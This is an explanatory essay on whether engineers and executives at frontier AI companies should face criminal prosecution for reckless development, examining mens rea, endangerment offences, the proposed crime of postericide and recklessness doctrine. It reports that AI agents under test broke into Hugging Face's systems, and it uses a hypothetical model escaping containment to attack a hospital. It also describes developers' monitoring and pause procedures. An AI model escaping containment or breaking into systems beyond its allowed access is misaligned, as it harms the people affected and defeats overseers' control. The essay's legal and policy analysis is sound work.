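# Should individuals face criminal liability for reckless frontier AI development?

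## What criminal liability requires, and who decides what in an AI company

Individual criminal liability for AI development would mean prosecuting the scientists, engineers and executives who build the most capable AI systems when they create grave dangers. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them, and a developer is a company that trains such a model. The frontier AI statutes of California and New York provide for civil penalties against developers, not prison for their staff. Attention turned to liability in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Slabe (2026) argued in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that no existing criminal offence squarely fits that episode.

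Suppose that tests on a partly trained model suggest it could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Two researchers write to the executive in charge that the test environment may not contain the model, and that an escape could be catastrophic. The executive reads the memo, thinks about a rival's release date, and approves the next stage of training. Should that approval be a crime, and does the answer depend on whether anything then goes wrong? If it is a crime, is only the executive guilty, or also the manager who drew up the plan, the engineer who started the run, and the two researchers who went back to work after giving their warning?

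Models with that ability exist. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a human directing the steps. OpenAI had been more careful than the imagined executive. By then it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

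### Criminal law, civil law and regulation

The imagined approval could lead to three kinds of legal action. Anyone the escaped model harmed could bring a civil claim, and would have to show that the claim was more likely true than not. If they won, the company or its insurer would usually pay the damages. A regulator could act before anyone was harmed, by setting rules for testing, inspecting the developer, and fining or halting it for a breach. The state could also bring a criminal prosecution, in which it would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted employee could be sentenced to prison, a penalty the company could not take on for them.

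In Talk Android's *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges*, Duke University law professor Brandon Garrett discussed a crime that ChatGPT may have encouraged and stressed the heavier burden of proof in criminal cases. He added that prosecutors could reach a tech employee only indirectly, if at all.

Slabe's case for prosecuting despite that burden is that a conviction publicly condemns the conduct as wrong, whereas damages move money between two parties and leave that question open. Civil claims also need a victim who wants to sue, and Hugging Face chose a partnership with OpenAI instead of suing. Slabe is writing about prosecuting companies, but the point about condemnation also applies to individuals, who could go to prison as well. That severity is also the main reason for restraint. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, describes the orthodox view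 that society typically reserves criminal punishment for people who acted deliberately, with some exceptions, and leaves inadvertent harm to other remedies.

Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability of any kind imposed after harm occurs is inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. This objection has force against a criminal law that applies only after a disaster. It has less force against an offence of creating a danger or breaking a regulator's rules, because prosecutors can act before any harm occurs.

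### The parts of an offence

Most crimes require both conduct and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Result crimes such as manslaughter also require that the defendant's conduct caused a particular harm. American lawyers usually start from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose rules on mental states show the Code's influence. New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* is one version in force. English law has no single criminal code but uses much the same categories.

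Under the *Model Penal Code*, conduct means a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. An executive who approves a training run has plainly acted. A colleague who sees an alarm and leaves the run going has only failed to act, which is criminal only if the offence expressly covers such a failure or some other law imposes a duty to step in. An AI company's internal rulebook is not itself such a law.

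The prosecution must then prove the required state of mind for every material element of the offence. On a charge of recklessly causing death, it would not be enough that the executive knew the model was powerful, or knew that the test environment had weaknesses. The executive must have been aware of a risk that someone would die. The states of mind form a ladder:

| State of mind | What the prosecution must prove | Everyday example |
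|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person was trying to bring the harm about | A driver steers at a pedestrian in order to hit them |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the harm was practically certain, whatever the aim | A shopkeeper burns down the shop for the insurance, aware that the tenant asleep upstairs will almost certainly die |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver who is late for work overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming |
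| Negligence | The person failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed; for a crime, the failure must be gross | A parent leaves a loaded gun on the kitchen table without a thought for the toddler in the room |
| Strict liability | The conduct alone, with no proof of fault | A driver with a faulty speedometer breaks the speed limit |

The top four rungs run from most to least blameworthy. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, legislatures were meant to use them in place of words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Proof of a higher rung also satisfies a lower one, so proof of intention is enough for an offence that requires only recklessness. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only if the legislature has chosen it.

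Legislatures sometimes make negligence enough for criminal liability, even for grave offences. Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, reports that they expose company officers to as much as 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work. But according to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that defendants knew the facts that made their conduct criminal.

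For the executive with the memo, the mental states that matter most are recklessness and negligence, and the difference between them is awareness of the risk. An executive who read the warning can hardly deny knowing of the risk, but can still argue that it was small or worth taking. An executive who never saw the memo and never thought about containment is negligent at most. An executive who guesses what the memo contains and leaves it unopened falls between the two. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and the *Model Penal Code* deals with it by treating awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise.

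Ignored warnings can weigh heavily with a jury. Just Security recounts *People v. Knoller*, a California case in which Marjorie Knoller kept walking two large dogs unmuzzled through an apartment building after about thirty alarming incidents and repeated advice to muzzle and train them. The dogs killed a neighbour, and the jury convicted Knoller on every count, including second-degree murder.

Criminal law makes limited use of strict liability. New Hampshire, like the model statute, allows conviction without fault for violations, the lowest class of offence. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties, as Slabe notes. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is an exception that matters to executives. It allows a court to convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain regulatory crimes and did not, even if the officer took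 no part in them and did not know about them.

### Who approves each stage of a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment. Splitting the research phase into planning and pretraining, further training, and evaluation shows more clearly who decides what. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks identify many of the people who sign off.

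In the first stage, planning and pretraining, the developer decides the model's size, data and computing budget, then trains it to predict enormous amounts of text. Top executives typically make these decisions because they involve so much money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve relevant development decisions based on the company's risk assessments. OpenAI's main safety review comes later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which the company said in August 2026 it would revise, has two danger levels, High and Critical. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, but only Critical models also need them during development.

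Further training turns the raw model into something useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. OpenAI has recently become much more specific about who is responsible for this stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. The company's eventual aim is a "safety case", the sort of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A second team member writes a dissent report on flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head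 of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI said it was still putting these guidelines into practice.

During evaluation, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. At OpenAI, they report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that can determine whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research. The panel also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. It only makes recommendations, and under the *Preparedness Framework* "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. That phrase is much vaguer than the list of veto-holders in the September guidelines, which would matter to a prosecutor trying to establish who was responsible for the decision.

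Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and outsiders may know little about that use. Anthropic undertakes to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage by the model or runaway automation of research than those it has already analysed publicly. Some decisions at this stage fall to people far below the executives. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so the person who fails to pause it in time may be an on-call engineer.

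For release, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same risk, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, as with evaluation.

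All these arrangements are internal, and a veto held under company policy does not by itself create a legal duty to use it. That gap may narrow, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. So far, though, the duties fall on companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns compliance with California's act to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the EU's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited, and names no individual as responsible for either.

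The same procedures produce records that, together with OpenAI's dissent reports, would show a court who had warned whom, and when. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command, and it documents each report and its findings. In March 2026 it announced wider channels, including a route for informal questions (Anthropic, 2026).

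### The argument in five premises

The case for prosecuting individuals is a chain of claims:

1. Creating a grave danger to other people can deserve punishment.
2. Some decisions in frontier AI development meet a criminal standard of fault.
3. Investigators can identify the individuals responsible for those decisions.
4. The threat of prosecution would make development safer.
5. The benefit of that threat would exceed its cost.

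If all five claims are true, the case for exposing those individuals to criminal liability is strong. Some people could reach the same conclusion with fewer. Someone who thinks deserved punishment is reason enough could stop after the claim about identifying individuals, and someone interested only in safety could skip the claim about desert.

The disagreement over deserved punishment is about luck. If the executive approves the run and the model stays contained, the decision was as careless as if the model had escaped, but there is no victim. The dispute over fault is largely about uncertainty. Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative models arguably shields their creators from charges that require knowledge. A developer's own test results can weaken that protection by turning a vague worry into a written finding about a particular model.

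Identifying the individuals responsible is hard partly because decisions are dispersed and partly because outsiders lack access to company information. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability. Prosecutors can use files such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's only if they can obtain them.

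Whether the threat of prosecution would make development safer depends on how people respond to it. They might test more and stop sooner, or they might write fewer memos. Slabe expects few convictions even of companies and hopes instead that industry practice will change, so the argument for prosecution holds only if people usually respond by taking more care. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly because a rule that convicts careful and careless developers alike would deter work that society wants. Requiring proof of fault reduces this deterrent effect, but a careful researcher must still trust a jury to recognise that care, perhaps years later and after a disaster.

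## Endangerment: punishing people for creating a risk

Suppose the executive who read the memo approved the next stage of training, and the model never got out. A prosecutor could not charge the executive with manslaughter, because nobody has died. Any charge would have to be for creating the danger, under an endangerment offence, which does not require that harm follow. Some driving offences work this way. Whether such an offence could cover a decision about an AI model depends on how much danger the prosecutor has to prove.

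### How much danger the prosecutor must prove

German criminal lawyers distinguish concrete endangerment, in which the conduct actually put someone at risk, from abstract endangerment, in which the conduct was of a dangerous kind but may not have put anyone at risk. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, explain the difference mainly with traffic offences.

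| Kind of offence | Example | Main facts the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Result crime | Reckless manslaughter, *Model Penal Code* section 210.3 | Someone died, the defendant's conduct caused the death, and the defendant consciously disregarded the risk of death |
| Concrete endangerment | Drunk driving that endangers others, German Criminal Code section 315c | The defendant drove while unfit through drink and thereby put a person or valuable property in danger |
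| Concrete or abstract endangerment | Reckless endangerment, *Model Penal Code* section 211.2 | The defendant's conduct put someone in danger of death or serious injury, or might have done, and the defendant consciously disregarded that risk |
| Abstract endangerment, fixed limit | Driving over the alcohol limit, British Road Traffic Act 1988 section 5 | The defendant drove with more than the permitted amount of alcohol in the body |
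| Abstract endangerment, licence | Having a gun without a certificate, English Firearms Act 1968 section 1 | The defendant had the gun and had no certificate for it |

German law also punishes the unfit driver who endangers nobody, but the maximum sentence is one year instead of five. The *Model Penal Code* covers both situations with a single offence. Section 211.2 applies to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place" someone else at risk of being killed or seriously hurt, so the prosecutor does not have to identify a victim. A driver who recklessly takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road is guilty even if the road is empty, because a car might have been coming.

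Under a fixed limit, the prosecutor does not have to prove any danger. A driver who had shown in tests that a few drinks did not affect their driving would still break the law by exceeding the alcohol limit. Licensing laws for guns, explosives and nuclear material work the same way.

Moriarty's *Dumb and Dumber* (2010) recounts that before Section 211.2 appeared in 1962, American law had only scattered prohibitions on particular dangers, such as reckless driving or abandoning a refrigerator in which a child could get trapped. Some states copied the new offence almost exactly, as Pennsylvania did in *Recklessly endangering another person*. Moriarty counted thirty states with a general endangerment offence in 2010. Neither California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, nor the federal government had one.

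England has no general endangerment offence either, as Duff notes in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, so a prosecutor there has to find a specific one. One example is damaging property while reckless about endangering someone's life. One defendant, Parker, set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house and argued that the neighbours had been out and so were never in danger. The argument failed because the offence required only recklessness about whether the fire would endanger them.

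In American states that have a general endangerment offence, it is usually a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of about a year in prison. New York's felony version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, applies only to people who create a grave risk of death and show "a depraved indifference to human life". These offences cover danger to "another person", and their wording doesn't distinguish between endangering one stranger and endangering a city.

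### Two equally reckless people, one death

A second executive, at another company, might read a similar memo and approve a similar run, but this time the model escapes and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The second executive was no more reckless than the first, but under the *Model Penal Code* reckless manslaughter is a felony and reckless endangerment only a misdemeanour. Philosophers use the term moral luck for the general problem that people seem to deserve more blame because of outcomes they did not control.

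The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think the two executives deserve the same punishment. In *Results don't Matter* (2011), they argue that choosing to risk harm to others for insufficient reasons is necessary and sufficient for blame. According to Walen's review of their book, *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they reason that people control what they choose to do, but no longer have that kind of control over the outcome once they have created a risk. They conclude that the outcome cannot change what people deserve.

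This theory would convict the lucky executive, but two of its restrictions would protect many other people in an AI company. Simons reports in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that Alexander and Ferzan would always require conscious awareness of the risk, and would impose liability only for the last act of creating it. Someone who draws up a dangerous training plan and can still withdraw it would not yet be punishable. If the model could escape at any moment during training, the last act is probably starting the run. If the model is dangerous only in the hands of outsiders, the last act is releasing it.

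The *Model Penal Code*'s drafters had much the same instinct as Alexander and Ferzan. According to Moriarty, they thought that a person's intentions and conscious risk-taking showed who was dangerous and blameworthy, while the result might depend on chance, such as whether a competent emergency doctor was nearby. They still kept heavier penalties for actual harm, because the public resents a death far more than a near miss and they believed the law needed public support. The need for public support gives no reason to think the public's feeling is right.

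Duff's *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?* offers such a reason, though it justifies only a small difference in sentence. Duff distinguishes attacking people from endangering them. A gunman who shoots at someone and misses has failed, and cannot be glad he missed unless he gives up the aim he had when he fired. A careless driver who hits nobody has not failed at anything and can be sincerely relieved. If the driver does kill someone, a court should presume that the driver is as distressed as a decent person would be, since nothing about careless driving rules that out. Killing is still worse than nearly killing, and the sentence should mark the difference. But Duff sees punishment as a way of communicating blame, and a much longer sentence is not needed to convey what the driver already feels.

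Duff developed the argument to cover negligent people who take fairly modest risks. It fits the executive less well, because someone who reads a warning of catastrophe and goes ahead shows more indifference than a driver whose attention wanders. Even so, Duff disagrees with Alexander and Ferzan only about how much extra punishment the unlucky executive deserves, and none of them thinks the lucky one should go free. For the most extreme dangers, there is also a practical reason to punish before harm occurs, because a disaster that destroyed the courts would leave nobody to try the people responsible.

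### Rules that also catch safe conduct

Punishing people whose conduct was safe is harder to justify. In *Overcriminalization* (2007), the philosopher Douglas Husak argues for tight limits on offences that cover harmless behaviour. One of these limits, as Duff and Marshall describe it, is that more than half of the people who commit such an offence must cause harm or create an unjustified risk. Husak accepts that a workable law may sometimes have to punish people who know that their conduct is safe, but thinks society should tolerate this reluctantly.

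Duff and Marshall are less troubled by it, and they explain why through the development of traffic law. Suppose the state began by only urging people to drive safely. Some would ignore the advice, and conscientious drivers would still not know how fast was too fast or how much they could drink. Published guidelines would help, but drivers overrate their skill and would make exceptions for themselves. An official exception for anyone who can safely exceed the limit would not solve this, because overconfident drivers would think it covered them. So the state needs firm limits, even though they will bind some drivers who do not need them. If the limits are reasonable, citizens ought to obey them, and a driver who breaks one does wrong even if the driving was perfectly safe, because the driver has broken a fair rule that protects everybody.

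The same reasoning could support making it a crime to train a sufficiently powerful model without a licence. A company convinced that its containment was excellent would resemble a driver convinced that drink has no effect on them, and it would also be under pressure to release before its rivals. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because governments know a great deal about the risks of drunk driving, which drunk drivers judge poorly, whereas the developer of a new AI model may understand its risks better than any legislator. A legislature could therefore easily set the limit in the wrong place, forbidding safe work and allowing dangerous work.

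However, a government could examine every frontier training run, unlike every car journey, because only a few companies can afford one. Duff and Marshall suggest that highly skilled drivers might earn exemptions by passing a test, but worry about the cost of such a scheme. For AI, that cost would be small compared with the cost of training. A licensing offence with individual assessment would therefore catch safe conduct less often than a fixed limit on model size would, and would come closer to meeting Husak's condition.

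### Postericide

Endangerment offences in national codes were written with cars, guns and fires in mind. In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes an endangerment offence for dangers to the whole human species. She calls it postericide and defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". It would be an international crime, alongside genocide and war crimes.

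McKinnon has in mind conduct that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process able to kill everyone quickly or to reduce the population until it can no longer recover. As with drunk driving, the prosecution would have to show that the defendant's act was of the prohibited type, but not that the act itself could have caused the catastrophe. Only groups such as states and large companies could probably commit postericide, but international courts try individuals, so prosecutors would also need rules for connecting a person to what the group did.

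McKinnon bases the crime on the suffering of people who would live through a near extinction as the institutions that protect their lives and rights collapsed. This avoids having to prove that the end of humanity would be bad in itself, a much more contested claim that international courts should not decide.

The proposal is relevant to AI because it covers recklessness. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a rival crime of "omnicide", limited to the intentional destruction of humanity. Researchers who hope their model will cure diseases, and accept some chance that it will kill everyone, could be guilty of postericide but not omnicide.

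Nobody can put an exact figure on most of these risks. McKinnon's answer comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that we may ignore the exact probability of a disaster, above some minimal level, when three conditions hold:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. The likelihood is significant, because the mechanism that would cause the loss is well understood and the conditions for it are building up.
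3. The cost of prevention is not excessive, given the size of the possible loss and other important demands on resources.

McKinnon's two worked examples are about climate change, whose mechanism scientists understand well. In one, a president takes the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which then loses its force. In the other, a company's scheme to cool the planet stops abruptly after a financial crash.

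AI plainly meets the condition about massive loss, and people disagree about the cost of prevention. The condition about mechanism is harder to meet. McKinnon herself grouped AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as "less well understood" dangers, for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory than for global warming or nuclear war. The evidence has improved since 2017. OpenAI's tests of Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face give a concrete picture of one part of a possible mechanism, in which a model gets out and attacks computers, but they do not show how such an attack would bring humanity close to extinction. A defendant could reasonably argue that AI still fails Shue's test.

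McKinnon also acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, and says its existing offences all require intention. The legal philosopher Larry May holds that an international crime must usually target people as members of a particular group, such as a religion or nationality, which would exclude a danger to everyone. McKinnon replies that widespread violations of basic rights are enough to make something an international crime. McKinnon leaves two practical objections open. Adding the crime might weaken an already fragile legal system, and it might lead the rich and powerful people engaged in such conduct to hide it, which could make the danger worse.

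Concealment is a serious problem for AI because outsiders depend on developers for most of what they know about unreleased models. Jurisdiction is also a problem. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh, 2021) explains that a panel of lawyers proposed adding "ecocide", a crime of environmental destruction, to the crimes covered by the International Criminal Court. Postericide could be added too, but neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, has joined the court.

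### Whether AI developers place people in danger

National endangerment offences do not depend on any treaty, so a state could use or copy section 211.2 now. It could do so even though an AI disaster might threaten everyone. A person who fires a gun in a populated area endangers whoever happens to be there, and a court upheld a conviction on those facts, according to notes published by the Hawaii State Legislature. A prosecutor would not need to mention extinction, because danger to one person is enough. In the case of the memo, the easiest danger to prove might be the risk to hospital patients if the model attacked the hospital's computers.

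Disagreement about the probability is a bigger obstacle. Experts can measure how often a model breaks out of a test environment, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that a later model will kill millions of people. Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, raises a deeper problem that affects even ordinary cases. By the time of the trial, everyone knows that the harm did not happen, so it is unclear in what sense there was ever a real risk, apart from what the defendant believed. Westen concludes that probabilities cannot explain most offences based on section 211.2, and that courts should instead consider what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For an AI model that stayed contained, courts would ask whether some small change, such as one more attempt at a known weakness, would have let it out. Engineers could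 often answer that question from the system's logs, but they would find it much harder to say what would have had to be different for a contained model to cause a global catastrophe.

The *Model Penal Code* covers conduct that "may place" someone in danger, whereas the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* (2014) requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk" of serious injury, so a New York defendant could call experts to testify that there was no such risk. The law of recklessness governs how large a risk must be and what might justify taking it. But Robinson complains that offences modelled on the *Model Penal Code* do not specify in advance which risks they prohibit, and leave almost everything to the definition of the defendant's state of mind. An engineer could read section 211.2 carefully and still not know whether starting a planned training run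 would be a crime.

The remaining difficulty is that much of the harm from AI would come through other people's later decisions. Moriarty describes a party where people were taking drugs and a guest found a loaded pistol under a sofa. He tried to make it safe using steps he had learned from television, but he got them in the wrong order and shot a woman dead through the floor. Moriarty asks what the law could do about whoever left the gun there. That person was not an accomplice, because accomplices must normally intend to help with the crime, and a court might well decide that the guest's recklessness caused the death, rather than theirs. Reckless endangerment avoids both problems, because leaving a loaded gun among people taking drugs is dangerous in itself. Moriarty objects that the usual penalty is too light when someone has died.

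A developer that released a powerful hacking model with flimsy safeguards would be in a similar position to the gun's owner. Liability is more doubtful for a researcher who helps train a model that will be dangerous only if colleagues later decide to release it without safeguards. Duff and Marshall think citizens may well have some duty to consider how others could misuse what they leave lying around, but they doubt people would agree on what that duty requires. This is one reason they prefer detailed rules on who may own a gun and how to store it.

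If a model escapes and does damage without human direction, no other person's choice comes between the developer and the harm. Duff and Marshall observe that it is harder to shift responsibility onto someone who cannot bear it, such as a young child who picks up a gun. A court cannot hold a model responsible either. The executive who approves a run in a weak test environment is therefore easier to convict than a researcher whose work becomes dangerous through other people's choices.

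Some people who want to stop dangerous AI development doubt that existing endangerment law would help them, because they think American law is reluctant to act on speculative dangers. In their view, courts punish conduct similar to what has killed people before, such as firing into a crowd or building a bridge from poor materials. An AI company's lawyers would argue that training a model is nothing like these things, and prosecutors would have to win that argument before they reached the facts of the case.

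Offences such as driving over the limit avoid that argument because the legislature has already decided that the conduct is too dangerous, so courts don't have to decide it for each defendant. But legislatures set alcohol limits using evidence about crashes, and there is no similar record for catastrophes caused by AI. A licensing offence needs less evidence. The legislature need only be satisfied that someone independent should check the work before it begins, and the prosecutor need only prove that the defendant went ahead without permission. However, the conviction would be for avoiding the check, which is a lesser wrong than recklessly endangering millions of people, and a long prison sentence would be hard to justify for that alone.

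## Recklessness: when a known risk becomes a crime

To convict the executive who approved the training run of reckless endangerment, or of reckless manslaughter if someone had died, a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, it has four elements:

1. The defendant was aware of the risk and went ahead anyway.
2. The risk was substantial.
3. The risk was unjustifiable.
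4. Disregarding it was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would have done in the defendant's situation.

*People v. Hall* (2000) is one of the most careful American judgments on this definition. In 1997 Nathan Hall, an eighteen-year-old lift operator at Vail, skied straight down a steep, bumpy run, leaning back and out of control. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who died of head injuries. Two lower courts threw out the charge of reckless manslaughter, the second because it thought a risk of death was substantial only if death was more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that rule and sent Hall to trial.

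Pique Newsmagazine's *Ski industry takes note of conviction* reports that every juror was a skier or snowboarder. The jury convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, which carried up to 16 years in prison. He was sentenced to 90 days in jail and three years' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

### Negligence, extreme indifference and the English test

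The offence Hall's jury chose does not require awareness of the risk, though under the Code the other three elements also apply to negligence. So if the executive persuaded a jury that they had never understood the memo's warning, a charge based on negligence might still succeed, provided the offence could be committed negligently.

A reckless killing can also be murder under section 210.2 of the Code if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and New York has a similar rule. In *People v. Roe* (1989), a fifteen-year-old loaded a shotgun with a mixture of live and dummy shells, pointed it at a thirteen-year-old and fired. LexPlug's *People v. Roe* explains that the court judged his indifference from the circumstances and not from his state of mind. New York's highest court later changed its approach, and since *People v. Feingold* (2006) prosecutors there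 have had to prove that the defendant actually did not care whether someone died. An AI executive who had paid for serious safeguards, even inadequate ones, would have a good defense to such a charge, while one who had ordered staff to switch off the containment to save a week would be more vulnerable to it.

Under *Caldwell*, a decision of the early 1980s, English courts could find a defendant reckless for giving no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in 2003 in a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who lit some newspapers behind a Co-op shop and left, assuming the fire would go out. The fire caused more than £1m of damage, according to e-lawresources' *R v G & R*. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions. To be reckless, a defendant must now be aware of a risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances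 the defendant knows about.

The English test does not require the risk to be substantial, or the defendant's conduct to be a gross deviation from a reasonable standard. In a case about a small chance of an enormous disaster, the defence would therefore lose one of its best arguments, that the disaster was too unlikely for the risk to be substantial. Most of the trial would then be about whether the risk was reasonable to take.

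### Awareness of a particular danger

Defendants rarely admit that they saw the danger, so jurors usually have to infer that they did. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed jurors to consider a defendant's training and experience, and what a reasonable person with that background would have understood. Hall had raced at school, under a coach who taught his skiers to stay in control. A machine-learning researcher's expertise would count similarly. But if jurors conclude that the defendant missed a risk that others would have seen, they must acquit on any charge that requires recklessness.

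The heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe for years. On 25 February 2015 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 30 May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At an Axios conference on 17 September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses dangers that include models acting against their developers' wishes and helping people make biological weapons.

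American rules of evidence generally let prosecutors use a defendant's own words, so a jury could hear statements like these. The speaker would then find it very hard to claim that nobody had imagined such a disaster. But the statements would not prove that the speaker was aware of the risk in a particular decision. Amodei's 25% is an estimate for a whole technology, developed by many companies and governments over many years, and does not show how much of the danger comes from approving one training run.

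The Colorado judges insisted on this sort of precision about the size of a risk. Driving a truck is not especially dangerous unless its brakes are failing. Installing a heater is usually safe, but a Connecticut installer created a risk of "catastrophic fire" by wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. The same precision makes sense for awareness. A truck driver may know that trucks kill thousands of people a year without knowing that his own brakes are about to fail. Similarly, an executive may believe that AI could end humanity and have no idea that there is a hole in a particular test environment.

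A prosecutor would be wrong to calculate the risk of a particular decision from the general figure by assuming that all decisions contribute equally. If a thousand decisions across the industry did share a 25% chance of disaster equally, each would carry a chance of about 1 in 3,500, which is significant when the disaster is that large. But most decisions probably add almost nothing to the danger, and an executive may sincerely believe that their own company's work reduces it.

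Company documents would be much better evidence. A safety framework shows that the developer had identified a danger in advance and decided at what point a model would need extra protection. An evaluation can show that a particular model has reached that point, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. The memo in the imagined case is more specific, because it identifies a weakness in the place where the model is about to run. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive read and understood it.

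These documents could also help the defence. Suppose the executive relies on a reasoned risk report that concludes an escape is very unlikely. Under section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the defendant lacked the required state of mind. The report would be good evidence of an honest mistake, unless emails showed that the executive had pressed its writers to tone it down.

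### Wilful blindness

An executive who suspects a risk may avoid confirming it. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied a rival's fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found no infringement. Under the court's opinion, published by FindLaw, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to be true and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's failure to tell the lawyer about the copying was strong evidence of both.

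This was a civil case, but the court took the doctrine from criminal law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) pointed out that the court's test could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge. The test is demanding because it requires an active effort to avoid the truth. The court rejected a lower court's version, in which "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was enough, because it lacked that requirement. An executive who cancels an evaluation because the early results look alarming has made such an effort, but one who never thought of ordering the evaluation has not.

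Prosecutors would seldom need the doctrine of wilful blindness to prove recklessness. An executive who leaves a memo unopened because it probably says that the model could escape already knows of that risk. The doctrine matters more for crimes that require knowledge of a fact, such as knowingly giving a regulator false information about a test. It would not help prosecutors convict a manager who has arranged things so that no suspicion ever arises.

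### How large a risk is substantial

Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and a driver overtakes in a way that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths per occasion if people took the same risk many times.

| Decision | Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
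|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Overtaking | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

If "substantial" means only probability, the driver's risk is a hundred times larger, and a court could convict the driver and acquit the executive. If it means probability multiplied by harm, the executive's risk is ten thousand times larger.

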